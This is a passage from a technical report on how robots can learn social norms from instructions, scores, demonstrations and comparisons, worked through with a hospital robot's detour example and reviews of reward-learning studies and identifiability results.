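At the fork, criticism has the least effect when the robot is most likely to enter the examination room, which is when instruction has the most. With β = 1 and a step size of 1, the instruction "go round" raises the entry penalty c by p, the probability that the robot enters, whereas a score of f for entering raises it by −f · (1 − p). At c = 0, where the robot nearly always enters, "go round" raises c by 0.94, as the nurse's detour did, while a score of −2.2 raises it by only 0.13. At c = 5, where the robot enters about 10% of the time, the same instruction adds 0.10 and the same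 score adds 1.98.

### Why the score loss is not a likelihood

Hsiung and colleagues call the score loss a pseudo-loss. It has no lower bound when the score f is negative. For a score of −2.2, it equals 2.2 · log π(a | s), which decreases without limit as the probability of the action approaches zero. The instruction loss comes from a probability, which is at most 1, so it never falls below 0. It approaches 0 as the robot becomes certain to take the named action.

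The score loss can be read as a likelihood only if the teacher gives the score f with probability π(a | s)^f. At c = 5, this formula gives 164 for a score of −2.2 for entering, which can't be a probability. Rescaling the values to sum to 1 wouldn't produce a sensible teacher either. Since π is at most 1, π^−2 is never smaller than π^2, so this teacher would be at least as likely to give −2 as +2 for any action, including the best one.

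A learner could instead use a different loss for negative scores:

bounded loss = −|f| · log(1 − π(a | s))

This corresponds to a teacher who praises an action with probability π(a | s) and criticises it otherwise. The size of the score is the number of times she praises or criticises it. The table gives both losses when entering the room has a score of −2.2.

| Penalty c | Score loss | Bounded loss |
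|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | 6.3 |
| 5 | −5.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | −15.9 | 0.002 |
| 20 | −37.9 | less than 0.000001 |

With both losses, a higher penalty always fits better, as it did for the nurse's demonstrations, but the losses differ in how much they keep raising it. A thousand steps on a single detour took c to about 9.7, because each step was smaller than the last. With the score loss, a thousand steps on a single stored score of −2.2 would take c to nearly 2,200, because each step eventually adds about 2.2. A robot with that penalty would stay out of the room even in an emergency, when staff want it to go through.

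The risk is much smaller if the robot chooses its own moves and uses each score only once. As the penalty grows, the robot enters the room less often, so it receives the score less often. At c = 10, the average increase per visit to the fork is only 0.0016. Reusing old scores, as some learning algorithms do to learn more from the same data, would remove this protection.

With the bounded loss, criticism has the most effect when the robot is most likely to be wrong. A score of −2.2 raises c by 2.07 when c is 0 and by 0.22 when c is 5. But one problem with the teacher model behind this loss is how it treats two equally good routes. The robot takes each with a probability of at most one half, so the model predicts that the teacher will criticise a good choice at least half the time.

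Teachers also make mistakes. He, Chen and An point out in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* that trainers who are unsure which action is best are likely to praise inferior ones. A learner can allow for this by assuming that, say, 10% of judgements are wrong. It then assigns every judgement a probability of at least 0.1, so no single judgement can add more than 2.3 to the loss.

None of this makes a harsher score count as evidence of a stronger norm. For that, the learner needs a model of how large the scores should be. For example, it could assume that scores vary around the advantage of the action under the best policy, with normally distributed noise. The loss is then

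(f − Adv(s, a))² / 2σ²

apart from a constant, where σ is the size of the noise. For a score of −2.2, the minimum is at c = 5, as in the earlier advantage reading, so the estimate is finite if the nurse really does rate actions in this way.

### Six simulated teachers

Although the abstract of Hsiung and colleagues' paper refers to learning from humans, the teachers in their 5-by-10 grid were all programs. There were six basic models:

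| Teacher | Signal | Considers the robot's current policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | The best action in the current state | No |
| Myopic raw advantage | The action's advantage under the teacher's own best policy | No |
| Myopic ranked advantage | The same advantage, converted to a whole number from −2 to 2 | No |
| Myopic ranked path-cost | How good the action is if the robot acts perfectly afterwards, with an extra penalty for an immediate violation | No |
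| Forward-looking raw advantage | The action's advantage under the robot's current policy, with a high discount factor | Yes |
| Forward-looking ranked advantage | The same advantage, converted to a whole number from −2 to 2 | Yes |

Converting advantages to ranks can change whether a teacher gives praise, as well as the scale of the feedback. Under the best policy, no action has an advantage above 0, so a teacher who reports raw advantages never praises, and the best action has no effect on the score loss. If a ranking gives the best action +2, the same teacher praises as well as criticises.

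The researchers varied the robot's discount factor from 0.1 to 0.9, tracked learning for 100 episodes of up to 100 steps each, and averaged the results over 50 random seeds. To measure performance, they started the robot once from each of the 50 cells and had it always take its highest-valued action. They recorded goal success, which is the share of starts from which the robot reached the goal within 50 steps, and the average number of norm violations before it revisited a cell or had visited every cell.

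Readers have to consider the two measures together, because a robot that stays still or moves back and forth between two permitted cells commits no violations. The count stops as soon as the robot revisits a cell. Neither measure compares the learned rewards with the teacher's, so a penalty of 6 and a penalty of 2,000 could produce identical results.

The published curves for teachers who gave only scores compare one forward-looking model with one myopic model. The outcome depended on the robot's own discount factor:

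| Teacher | Robot with a high discount factor | Robot with a low discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking ranked advantage | Reached the goal but committed many violations | Committed few violations but hardly ever reached the goal |
| Myopic ranked path-cost | Reached the goal with few violations | Committed few violations but reached the goal less often |

Hsiung and colleagues then combined path-cost scores with instructions. At each step, the teacher randomly gave one or the other, with the probability of an instruction set at 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 or 100%. The mixed teachers produced considerable goal success and very few violations. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more evaluation tended to increase goal success. A mixture of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation appeared to be the best compromise.

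That ratio is a weak basis for advice to human teachers. Hsiung and colleagues describe the effect of the exact proportions as modest, and they chose the best of seven mixtures on one small grid. The more useful result is that the learner worked with a wide range of mixtures, since a designer can't expect every teacher to keep to a prescribed one.

### Why looking ahead led to violations

According to Hsiung and colleagues, the forward-looking teacher scored an action by its long-term consequences, assuming a high discount factor regardless of the robot's own. The robot, however, interpreted the score as a judgement of the immediate consequence of its latest action.

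At the fork, with a true penalty of 5, a teacher with a discount factor of 0.9 would score entering at −2.2 under the best policy, because the time the robot saves by entering offsets more than half of the penalty. A shortsighted teacher, with a discount factor of 0.3, gives almost no weight to the distant goal and would score the same move at −4.1, which is closer to the true penalty.

A teacher who takes the robot's current policy into account can even end up praising what she would otherwise criticize. Suppose the robot hasn't yet learned to handle the long corridor well and takes 17 steps to reach the goal that way. The detour is then worth only 1.85, while the short route through the examination room is worth 3.1. If the robot chooses each route with equal probability at the fork, entering the room has an advantage of +0.62, so a forward-looking teacher would praise it for walking in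 on the patient. Her score is accurate given how badly the robot handles the corridor, but it leads the learner to make entry more likely.

A path-cost teacher judges the choice as if the robot would then take the corridor perfectly. This makes the detour worth 5.31, so entering is worse even before the teacher adds her extra penalty for the violation. Her scores also stay the same as the robot's habits change. Hsiung and colleagues argue that these scores match how the robot interprets feedback, which would explain why its discount factor affected goal success but not violations.

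The discount factor still matters for reaching the goal, because the robot has to plan ahead. With a discount factor of 0.3, a goal worth 10 that is seven steps away is worth only about 0.007 now. If the robot mistakenly assigns an ordinary colour a reward of 0.01, it will prefer staying on cells of that colour to heading for the goal. A penalty for entering a prohibited cell applies immediately, so even a very shortsighted robot takes it into account.

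This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effects of its parts. The two teachers differ in whether they consider the robot's policy and in how far ahead they look, and only the path-cost teacher adds a penalty for immediate violations. That penalty alone might account for much of the drop in violations. One could test this by giving the forward-looking teacher the same penalty or by removing it from the path-cost teacher.

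### From random mixtures to human teachers

The simulated teachers chose between instruction and evaluation at random. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that human teachers might teach the robot better or faster because they choose for a reason. The arithmetic at the fork gives this some support. If people tend to instruct after mistakes, as they did in Huang and colleagues' salad study, they will instruct when the robot's habits are wrong, which is when an instruction has the most effect. Their evaluations would then mostly follow successes and produce positive scores, which the score loss handles well.

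The dishwasher pods illustrate a problem, though. If people respond to a serious violation with "bad" instead of an instruction, a robot that habitually enters the examination room will learn very little from each response. At c = 0, a score of −1 for entering raises the penalty by only 0.06, whereas "go round" raises it by 0.94. The bounded loss would treat the two responses equally, because rejecting one of only two routes amounts to choosing the other.

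This learner ignores the evidence in a teacher's choice between instructing and evaluating. Suppose a nurse instructs the robot after 80% of its mistakes and 20% of its correct moves. She is then four times as likely to instruct after a mistake as after a correct move, so an instruction is evidence of a mistake even before the robot considers what she said. But the robot would first have to learn her habits, and Chi and Malle's results suggest that these change with her trust and the robot's progress.

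The simulated teachers also knew the best action in every state, and the robot had an accurate model of how its moves changed its position. It only had to learn the values of five colours it could already recognise. A hospital robot would first have to notice that an examination is in progress, and a few corrections could involve many features, such as the room, the time of day or the people inside. Hsiung and colleagues planned to test the algorithm with human teachers and in environments with many context-specific norms. They also acknowledged that giving the teacher and the robot one fixed discount factor each is a simplification.

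### Feedback about whole rooms

Later in 2022, the same four researchers, with Eric Rosen as first author, extended the approach in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*. They again compared simulated teachers in a grid world and found that a robot that responded to both instruction and evaluation could learn to reach its goal and minimise norm violations. They also let teachers give feedback on which rooms were acceptable to go through, instead of how to move through a room. This helped the robot learn faster and perform better.

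Teachers can save effort by giving feedback about whole rooms instead of individual moves. In a building with ten rooms of 20 cells each and four possible moves per cell, a teacher could comment on 800 combinations of cell and move, but only ten rooms. The saving may be smaller if the learner has recognised what the cells of a room have in common, because weights shared between cells already reduce the number of combinations that need feedback.

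It could also distinguish norm violations from inefficient moves, which scores for single moves cannot do. Going through the storeroom and walking in on an examination both had an advantage of about −2.2, but only the second broke a norm. If the robot asks which rooms are acceptable, the nurse can approve the storeroom and reject the examination room. The robot can then work out that the storeroom is a slow route. The nurse's answer is closer to one of Sumers and colleagues' descriptions than to an instruction, and it would remain useful in a building with different corridors.

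A teacher who judges a room still has to specify the context, since the same examination room is acceptable when it is empty. The robot also can't learn from that judgement how strong the norm is, or that it should lower its voice once inside. Teachers may also need to comment on single moves. Huang and colleagues let participants mark the part of each video that their feedback referred to, and participants marked shorter stretches when the robot had made a mistake. A nurse might approve of a robot's visit to a patient's room except the moment it spoke over the doctor.

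## Other ways to combine demonstrations with evaluations

Hsiung and colleagues' learner adds a loss for instructions to a loss for scores. Other researchers have learned from demonstrations first and then refined the result with evaluations, trained a separate reward model on each kind of signal and averaged the models, or inferred one reward function from all the signals at once. Given the same two signals from the nurse, these designs can produce quite different estimates of the entry penalty c. The last design, joint inference, follows directly from the rules of probability, so it is a useful standard for judging the others.

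### Multiplying the likelihoods

To infer a reward function from several kinds of signal, a learner has to work out how probable each signal would be under each candidate function. In reward-rational choice, the approach of Jeon and colleagues, the designer first lists the options the person had, then defines a grounding function that maps each option to a robot behavior whose reward the learner can calculate. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing instead. "Off" maps to the robot standing still for the rest of the run, and "nothing" maps to the robot carrying on. The learner then assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational and judges each option by the reward of the behavior it maps to.

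Jeon and colleagues interpret reward and punishment by mapping +1 to what the robot did and −1 to what the person had expected it to do. Suppose the robot enters the examination room and the nurse, who expected the detour, presses −1. The learner compares 5.31 with 8.1 − c and gets the same probabilities as if she had walked the detour herself. Under this reading, a demonstration and a bare −1 give the learner no more information than two demonstrations, and c still has no upper bound.

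A graded score can supply one. Suppose the nurse takes the detour once and later gives the robot −2.2 for entering. The robot assumes that her score is the advantage of the move under the best policy, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The posterior, which is the probability of each penalty in light of both signals, is then proportional to the prior times one likelihood per signal:

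P(c | detour, score) ∝ P(c) × P(detour | c) × P(score | c)

| Penalty c | One detour | Score of −2.2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 0.035 | 0.002 |
| 2.79 | 0.50 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.995 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.0000014 | 0.0000014 |

The figures for the score are probability densities, because a score can take any value, so only the ratios between rows matter. For penalties up to 2.79, entering is the best move and its advantage is 0, so the score is equally likely under all of them. But the detour is almost 9 times as likely at a penalty of 2.79 as at 0. For penalties above 5, the detour's likelihood barely changes, while the score's falls steeply. Together, the two signals are about 250,000 times as likely at c = 5 as at c = 10.

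The joint likelihood peaks at about c = 5.1. The prior matters much less than it did with the detour alone. The median estimate is about 5.1 whether the robot considers penalties up to 20 or up to 100.

This precision depends on the assumed noise. If the standard deviation were 3 instead of 1, the score would favour c = 5 over c = 10 by only about 4 to 1. A robot that underestimates the noise in the nurse's scores will therefore be far too confident in its upper bound.

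Jeon and colleagues combined signals in a planning problem for a robot arm, which had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They began with 1,371 candidate weightings of these goals. A designer's reward function that worked in two training scenes ruled out many of them, but some of the rest produced bad plans in two new scenes. After the learner also received one improved trajectory and one comparison between trajectories, every remaining candidate produced correct plans in all four scenes. The example assumed error-free answers, which the learner treated as hard constraints. It therefore shows that different signals can eliminate different mistakes, but not how well the method works with real teachers.

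### When the signals are not independent

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the signals are conditionally independent, meaning that once the reward function is given, knowing one signal doesn't help predict another. The detour and the score are related because both reflect the norm, but the assumption still holds if c accounts for the whole connection.

This assumption fails when the same mistake affects both the demonstration and the evaluation. If the nurse wrongly believes that an examination is in progress, she will both take the detour and criticise the robot for entering. The product counts these as two pieces of evidence, although both come from the same false belief. Repeated scores can cause a similar problem. If a bad shift makes the nurse score everything one point too harshly, then after three scores the robot treats the noise in their average as about 0.58 instead of 1,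 and becomes more confident in a penalty that is too high by 1.

The choice of signal can also carry information. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who switches a robot off has also decided not to correct it or explain what went wrong. They call this decision a meta-choice and model it in the same way, with each type of feedback as an option and its value given by the behaviour it is expected to lead to. The full likelihood then has an extra factor:

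P(type, signal | R) = P(type | R) × P(signal | type, R)

A learner can drop the first factor only if the person would have been equally likely to use that type of feedback under every candidate reward function.

Suppose the nurse could have stopped the robot at the door but let it enter and scored it afterwards. Stopping it would have been worth 0, and letting it continue was worth 8.1 − c. With β = 1, she would let it continue 96% of the time if c were 5, but only 13% of the time if c were 10. Her decision to let it continue favours the lower penalty by about 7 to 1, before the robot considers the score.

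But that calculation would mislead the robot if she was too far away to reach the button, or if she let the robot make the mistake to teach it. If the robot can't model such reasons, it may do better to ignore which signal she used than to treat it as a judgement of the norm.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons afterwards

A robot could first estimate the reward from demonstrations and then refine the estimate with feedback, rather than handle every signal at once. For instance, it could run inverse reinforcement learning on the nurse's walks and then use TAMER to adjust its behaviour. If the first stage passes on a full probability distribution and the second multiplies it by the remaining likelihoods, the result is the same as joint inference, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. But if the first stage passes on only its best guess, the second stage loses the information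 about how uncertain that guess was.

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduces DemPref, a method that uses demonstrations to form a prior over feature weights, then asks the person to compare pairs of trajectories. It chooses each pair to rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible, whichever trajectory the person prefers. In an extended version, the person ranks the two new trajectories together with the best one so far, so at least one option should be reasonable.

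Comparisons of this kind could give both upper and lower bounds on the entry penalty c. The robot might ask whether the nurse would prefer that it enter during an examination or take a 12-step detour. The detour is worth 3.14, so choosing it suggests that c is above 4.96, while choosing entry suggests that c is below 4.96. The robot can then ask about a longer or shorter detour. If she always prefers the detour, however long it is, the robot can only learn that c is above about 8.1, because even an endless detour is worth no less than 0.

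In simulation, a learner given one demonstration estimated the weights as accurately after 10 comparisons as a learner without a demonstration did after 30 in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in a reaching task with a robot arm. In the reaching task, where good demonstrations are harder to provide, three demonstrations gave worse results than one but better results than none. Palan and colleagues explain that additional poor demonstrations concentrate the prior more strongly on the wrong weights.

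They also had 15 people train a real robot arm to reach a goal without hitting a block, while keeping its hand low. Each person trained it once with Bayesian IRL from five demonstrations and once with DemPref from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. People judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and preferred that system, but they didn't find it significantly easier to use. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate. In several cases, IRL gave too much weight to avoiding the block, and when the block was closer than in training, the robot didn't try to reach the goal. One would expect this kind of error from demonstrations that set only a lower bound on a penalty, though Palan and colleagues also attribute it to the choice of features and the lack of variety in training.

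DemPref's first stage would need a change before it could learn prohibitions. For each demonstration, the published update multiplies the prior by exp(β · w · Φ), where Φ holds the demonstration's feature counts, and leaves out the sum over alternative routes. The nurse's detour has an entry count of 0, so this update makes a penalty for entering no more probable than an equally large bonus. The evidence for the norm comes entirely from comparing the detour with the short route she avoided, and the update doesn't make that comparison.

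Jeon and colleagues let a learner choose which signal to request, and found some support for starting with demonstrations. On simulated 25-by-25 grids, averaged over 50 reward functions, demonstrations were most useful early and comparisons later. Using both led to better behaviour on new grids than demonstrations alone, and took fewer requests than comparisons alone. That order may not suit a norm learner, though. If the first demonstration only shows the nurse walking past a storeroom they had no reason to enter, a comparison about an examination could be more useful.

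### Adding losses and averaging rewards

If each loss is the negative logarithm of a likelihood, adding the losses is the same as multiplying the likelihoods. But designers often give the losses different weights. At the fork, a weight of 0.01 on the score's loss moves the best estimate of c from 5.1 to 6.8. For squared errors, this weight is equivalent to assuming that the nurse's scores have a standard deviation of 10. A designer who chooses the weight just to make training run smoothly also makes this assumption, perhaps without realising it.

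Shaunak Mehta and Dylan Losey combined demonstrations, corrections and preferences in one reward model for robots that people physically guide. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) observe that the method adds loss terms whose influence depends on design choices such as sampling rates. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) say that the method interprets a demonstration by comparing it with slightly altered versions of itself. They object that this loses the information that the demonstration is also better than most other trajectories. A slightly altered detour still follows the long corridor, so comparing it with the original would reveal little about the examination room.

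*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025) trains a separate reward model on 10,000 examples of each of six types of simulated feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar states and actions, and comparisons between such groups. It then combines the six models' predictions, either by averaging them or by giving more weight to the less uncertain models.

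Averaging matched the best single type of feedback in HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the average of the single types. Metz and colleagues suggest that the models' uncertainty estimates may have been poor. The reward models may also have used different scales, since a comparison shows which option is better but doesn't set the units of reward.

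The table shows what each design would infer from one detour and one score of −2.2, with the settings described so far.

| Design | Estimate of c |
|---|---|
| Joint likelihood, noise of 1 | 5.1 |
| Detour first, then further training on the score alone | 5.0 |
| Added losses, with a weight of 0.01 on the score | 6.8 |
| Separate models averaged, after 1,000 training steps on the detour | 7.3 |
| Separate models averaged, after a million training steps on the detour | 10.8 |

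The averages are high because the detour model's penalty keeps rising as long as training continues. Joint inference avoids this because the score outweighs the detour's slight evidence for larger penalties. Training on the score alone erases the detour's influence, which happens to do no harm here. Brown and colleagues warn that a learner that uses demonstrations only at the start may forget what only the demonstrations contained.

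Metz and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true ones. They found that the correlation between the two was only weakly related to the performance of agents trained on the learned rewards. In a simulated humanoid task, agents came close to expert performance with poorly correlated rewards, while in a task with a four-legged robot, agents did worse than experts despite highly correlated rewards. Good behaviour during training is therefore weak evidence that a robot has learned how strong a norm is.

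### Ranking trajectories with LEOPARD

None of these experiments taught a social norm. Palan and colleagues' robot arm study used human teachers, but the experiments by Metz, Brown, Baur and their colleagues used only simulated teachers. In the simulated tasks, the closest equivalents to prohibited rooms are places such as cliffs and traps, which an agent should avoid because of what happens to it there, not because anyone demands it.

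Brown and colleagues' method, LEOPARD, learns from comparisons and from positive and negative demonstrations, which the teacher may also rank. It turns all of them into orderings of trajectories. A positive demonstration ranks above everything the agent has done so far, and a negative one ranks below it. For a trajectory τ that ranks above some others, the likelihood is

P(τ) = exp(β · R(τ)) / [exp(β · R(τ)) + Σ exp(β · R(lower-ranked trajectory))]

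The learner multiplies these terms for all the orderings and adds a separate penalty for rewards that change abruptly from one step to the next. It doesn't have to list every possible trajectory, so the method is practical in large environments. But it compares demonstrations only with trajectories it has seen. If the robot has never gone into the examination room, the nurse's detour provides no direct evidence against entering. The nurse could provide that evidence with a negative demonstration, for instance by steering the robot through the door and marking the trip as wrong.

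Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD in four simulated tasks, with 16 runs each, and compared it with two other methods that learn from positive demonstrations and preferences. One was AILP, an imitation method with an added loss for preferences. The other applied a neural-network version of IRL to the demonstrations, then refined the reward with preferences. The table gives the average final reward, with the other two methods at their best settings.

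| Task | LEOPARD | AILP | IRL, then preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 | 25 | 1,540 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | −172 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −684 | −1,720 |
| Ant | 2,630 | 150 | −766 |

These differences are large, but the comparison favoured LEOPARD in two ways. LEOPARD could use rankings of the demonstrations, which the other methods could not, and the researchers chose the amount of feedback based on how much LEOPARD needed to do moderately well.

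Combining signals helped less consistently. In Half Cheetah, preferences and positive demonstrations together did better than either alone, but in Lunar Lander and Ant, positive demonstrations alone did best. Each mixture contained less of each signal than the tests of that signal alone.

Cliff Walking is the task most like learning a prohibition, because each step off the cliff carries a penalty of 100. With positive demonstrations alone, the score was 580, and replacing some of them with negative ones raised it to 883. In Half Cheetah and Ant, the same change greatly reduced the score. These results make sense if negative demonstrations are mainly useful when a task contains a few things an agent must never do.

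The Cliff Walking averages exclude runs in which the agent's reward fell below −3,000 after the first round of training, usually because it had walked off the cliff many times. This excluded 2 of LEOPARD's 16 runs with preferences and positive demonstrations, and 3 of 16 with positive demonstrations alone. Leaving out such runs makes the averages less noisy, but for a robot learning norms, they would be the most important runs to report.

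### Four kinds of feedback in MAVRL

Baur and colleagues' method, MAVRL, infers one reward function from preferences, demonstrations, ratings and stops. Each type of feedback has its own likelihood, which for preferences and demonstrations is the usual Boltzmann model. The model for ratings assumes that a person judges the quality of a whole stretch of behaviour, with some noise, and converts that judgement into a grade using a series of cutpoints. The model for stops assumes that a person is more likely to stop the robot as it loses more value compared with the best available actions, with recent mistakes counting most. A stretch that nobody stops is also evidence, since a serious mistake would probably have led to a stop.

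Grades can bound a penalty from above and below. Suppose the nurse grades whole trips from 1 to 5, with cutpoints at 0, 2, 4 and 6, and a trip through the examination room is worth 8.1 − c, where c is the penalty. A grade of 2 is most probable at c = 7.1 and becomes less probable on either side. But a grade of 1 becomes more probable the larger the penalty, so it sets no upper bound. If the nurse gave every violation the lowest grade, the robot would be unable to tell serious violations from minor ones.

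Exact inference with all these likelihoods would require the learner to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward function. MAVRL uses variational inference instead, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. One neural network assigns each state and action a mean reward and an uncertainty, and another estimates Q-values. The training objective rewards the networks for making the feedback probable, for staying close to a prior, and for agreeing with each other through a version of the Bellman equation:

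R(s, a) ≈ Q(s, a) − γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action taken in the next state. Because the method learns the Q-value network along with the rewards, it doesn't have to solve the MDP again each time the rewards change.

Baur and colleagues say that this removes the need to choose weights for the different kinds of feedback. It does remove the explicit weights, but the designer still has to set or infer the noise in each likelihood, which affects how much each signal counts. At the fork, raising the assumed noise from 1 to 3 has the same effect as dividing the weight of the score's squared error by nine. Noise parameters do have the advantage that a researcher can check them against how people behave.

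On a 10-by-10 grid with a trap, different signals revealed different parts of the reward function. Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the expert's path but left much of the grid uncertain. Preferences covered more of the grid but sometimes assigned high rewards to places just because the agent often passed through them. Ratings identified the goal, and stops marked the areas to avoid. Stops would probably be most useful to a norm learner for learning prohibitions, but they reveal little about where to go instead.

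The researchers then trained agents on the learned rewards in three grid tasks and three control tasks. They scaled performance so that a random policy scored 0 and a nearly optimal policy trained on the true reward scored 100. Combining all four kinds of feedback was the best or nearly the best approach in four of the six tasks, and it scored 100 on two of the grids. In Lunar Lander, one of the exceptions, the agent trained with demonstrations alone scored 115.7, better than the policy trained on the true reward.

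Baur and colleagues also measured the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards on the grids. This distance is 0 for reward functions that differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling or constant shifts. With all four kinds of feedback, it was 0.481 on a grid with a cliff, 0.520 on one with a trap and 0.383 on one with sparse rewards. These were the lowest of any combination on the first two grids and the second lowest on the third.

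The agents scored 100 on the cliff grid even though the learned reward was some distance from the true one. On the sparse-reward grid, another combination had a slightly lower distance of 0.380, but its agents scored only 82.3.

Joint inference did better than averaging separately trained models in every task where the researchers compared the two. On the cliff grid, averaging scored 54.9. They also compared MAVRL with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which approximates the posterior by sampling many candidate reward functions. MAVRL performed comparably or better on the grids and took about 5 seconds per training run, while MCMC took more than 150. MCMC was too slow for the control tasks because it has to solve the MDP repeatedly.

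The simulated teachers chose in much the way the likelihoods assume, which gives joint inference an advantage it might not have with people. Baur and colleagues also tested corrupted feedback and altered environments, but they have not yet tried the method with human teachers.

In the main comparison, the combined learner also received more feedback in total. On the grids, it had one demonstration, 64 preferences, 64 ratings and 256 stops, while a learner with a single type of feedback had only the signals of that type. The researchers therefore ran another test in which every learner received the same number of signals, 64 in most tasks and 256 in Lunar Lander. They used a search program to choose how to divide the signals among the types.

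In the control tasks, combinations of feedback types matched or outperformed the best single type. On the small grids, though, one informative type often did better than a mixture, and the strongest combinations had only two types. A full demonstration and a single stop each counted as one signal in the budget, although they may take a teacher very different amounts of time.

The fork is an even smaller problem than those grids, and there too one informative signal provides most of the information. If the robot's model of the nurse's scores is right, a second score would narrow its estimate of c more than the detour does. But she can give a score only after the robot has entered the room or proposed entering it, whereas she can demonstrate the detour before the robot has disturbed a patient.

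## How far the signals determine the reward function

More demonstrations and scores make the robot's estimates more precise. But several reward functions can lead the nurse to walk and score in exactly the same way, and the robot can't tell these apart however much of this data it has. Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited data of a given kind would determine the true reward function.

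Skalse and colleagues sort reward functions into groups in two ways. Two reward functions belong to the same group for a signal, such as demonstrations, if they would produce the same data no matter how much was collected. They belong to the same group for a use, such as choosing a route, if they lead to the same result. A signal is good enough for a use when any two reward functions in the same group for the signal are also in the same group for the use, because every reward function that fits unlimited data then gives the right result.

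Suppose the nurse always takes the best route and the entry penalty c is the only unknown. Every c above 2.79 explains her detour, and a robot choosing a route in the same hospital can use any of these values. In the second hospital, where the detour takes 15 steps, the robot would enter the examination room if it used a penalty between 2.79 and 5.81 and stay out if it used a higher one. If it initially treated all penalties from 0 to 20 as equally likely, then after seeing the nurse's detours it would still give an 18% chance to c being between 2.79 and 5.81, the range that predicts a violation. With an initial range of 0 to 100, the chance would be 3%. Seeing the nurse take the same route again would not change either figure.

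Economists have the same difficulty when they infer people's preferences from their choices. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation over time. To predict the effect of a lower tax, researchers needed estimates of preferences that would still hold under conditions nobody had observed. A robot moving to the second hospital likewise needs an estimate of the norm that still holds under unobserved conditions.

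### A charge for leaving the room

The best-known change that demonstrations cannot reveal is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential can be any number, except that it must be 0 in a terminal state, where the task ends. The agent gains a state's discounted potential on arrival and loses it on departure, so by the end of the task everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. The Q-values of all actions in a given state therefore shift by the same amount, which leaves the advantages and the best action unchanged.

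Suppose the true penalty for entering the examination room is 5, the discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 5.56 in that room and 0 in every other state.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the room | −5 | −5 + 0.9 × 5.56 = 0 |
| Waiting in the room | 0 | 0.9 × 5.56 − 5.56 = −0.56 |
| Leaving the room | 0 | −5.56 |

The short route is worth 3.1 under both reward functions, because a penalty of 5.56 one step later is equivalent to a penalty of 5 now. The robot cannot avoid the penalty by staying inside, since a penalty of 0.56 per step forever also has a discounted total of 5.56, so it behaves identically under both functions.

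Anyone who inspected the shaped reward would misstate the norm, because the reward appears to permit entering the room and penalize leaving it. If a nurse deleted the odd penalty for leaving, she would remove the prohibition, and the robot would start cutting through the room. The EPIC distance that Baur and colleagues used to evaluate MAVRL would not reveal the problem, because shaping does not affect it.

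The two reward functions also lead to different behavior if a task ends inside the room. Suppose a delivery to the examination room is worth 4 and the robot switches off on arrival. Under the true reward, entering during an examination is worth 4 − 5 = −1, so the robot stays out. Under the shaped reward, entering is worth 4, so the robot goes in, and it never incurs the penalty for leaving. Adding the potential of 5.56 leaves the robot's behavior unchanged only if the robot has to leave the room later.

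### Moving reward between outcomes

When a move has an uncertain outcome, the learner may also be unable to tell which outcome the teacher minds. In an earlier example, the route past the open door carried a 10% chance of stumbling into the room. If the reward is −5 for stumbling in and 0 for passing safely, the expected reward of the move is −0.5. A reward of −0.5 for each outcome gives the same expected reward, and so the same Q-value and behaviour. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution, because it redistributes reward over the next state s′.

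Because of this freedom, a learned reward function can transfer badly to a new place. If the corridor in another hospital is so narrow that the chance of stumbling in is 50%, the true expected reward of the move is −2.5, but a robot that learned −0.5 for both outcomes will still predict −0.5. A robot that learned +23.1 for stumbling in and −3.1 for passing safely would be much further off, because those rewards also average −0.5 in the first hospital but average +10 in the narrow corridor.

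Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If an action in a given state has different outcome probabilities in two environments, then for any value, some reward function fits all the Q-values in the first environment and gives the action that expected reward in the second. Policies and advantages can be computed from Q-values, so they also leave the expected reward in the second environment undetermined.

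The proof allows a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible. Using a single penalty for every way of entering the room also rules out the strange rewards above. This result therefore matters less for a designer who describes norms with shared features than for one who trains a large network on whole transitions.

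### What each signal leaves open

Most signals in this report have a counterpart in the theorems of Skalse and colleagues, which assume unlimited data and a learner who knows how the teacher produces the signal:

| Signal | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Q-values | Redistribution over next states |
| Boltzmann-rational policy with known β | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| Advantages under the best policy or another known policy | Redistribution and potential shaping |
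| Optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |
| Return of every complete trip | Shaping with a potential of 0 at each starting state, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of complete trips | Shaping with one common potential at all starting states, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of partial trips | Rewards for impossible steps |

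The result for optimal policies assumes that the teacher sometimes takes each of the equally good actions. This excludes the all-zero reward function, under which the nurse would walk into the room now and then. The exact condition is that a new reward function R₂ fits if one can give each state a value Ψ(s) for which

expected value of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

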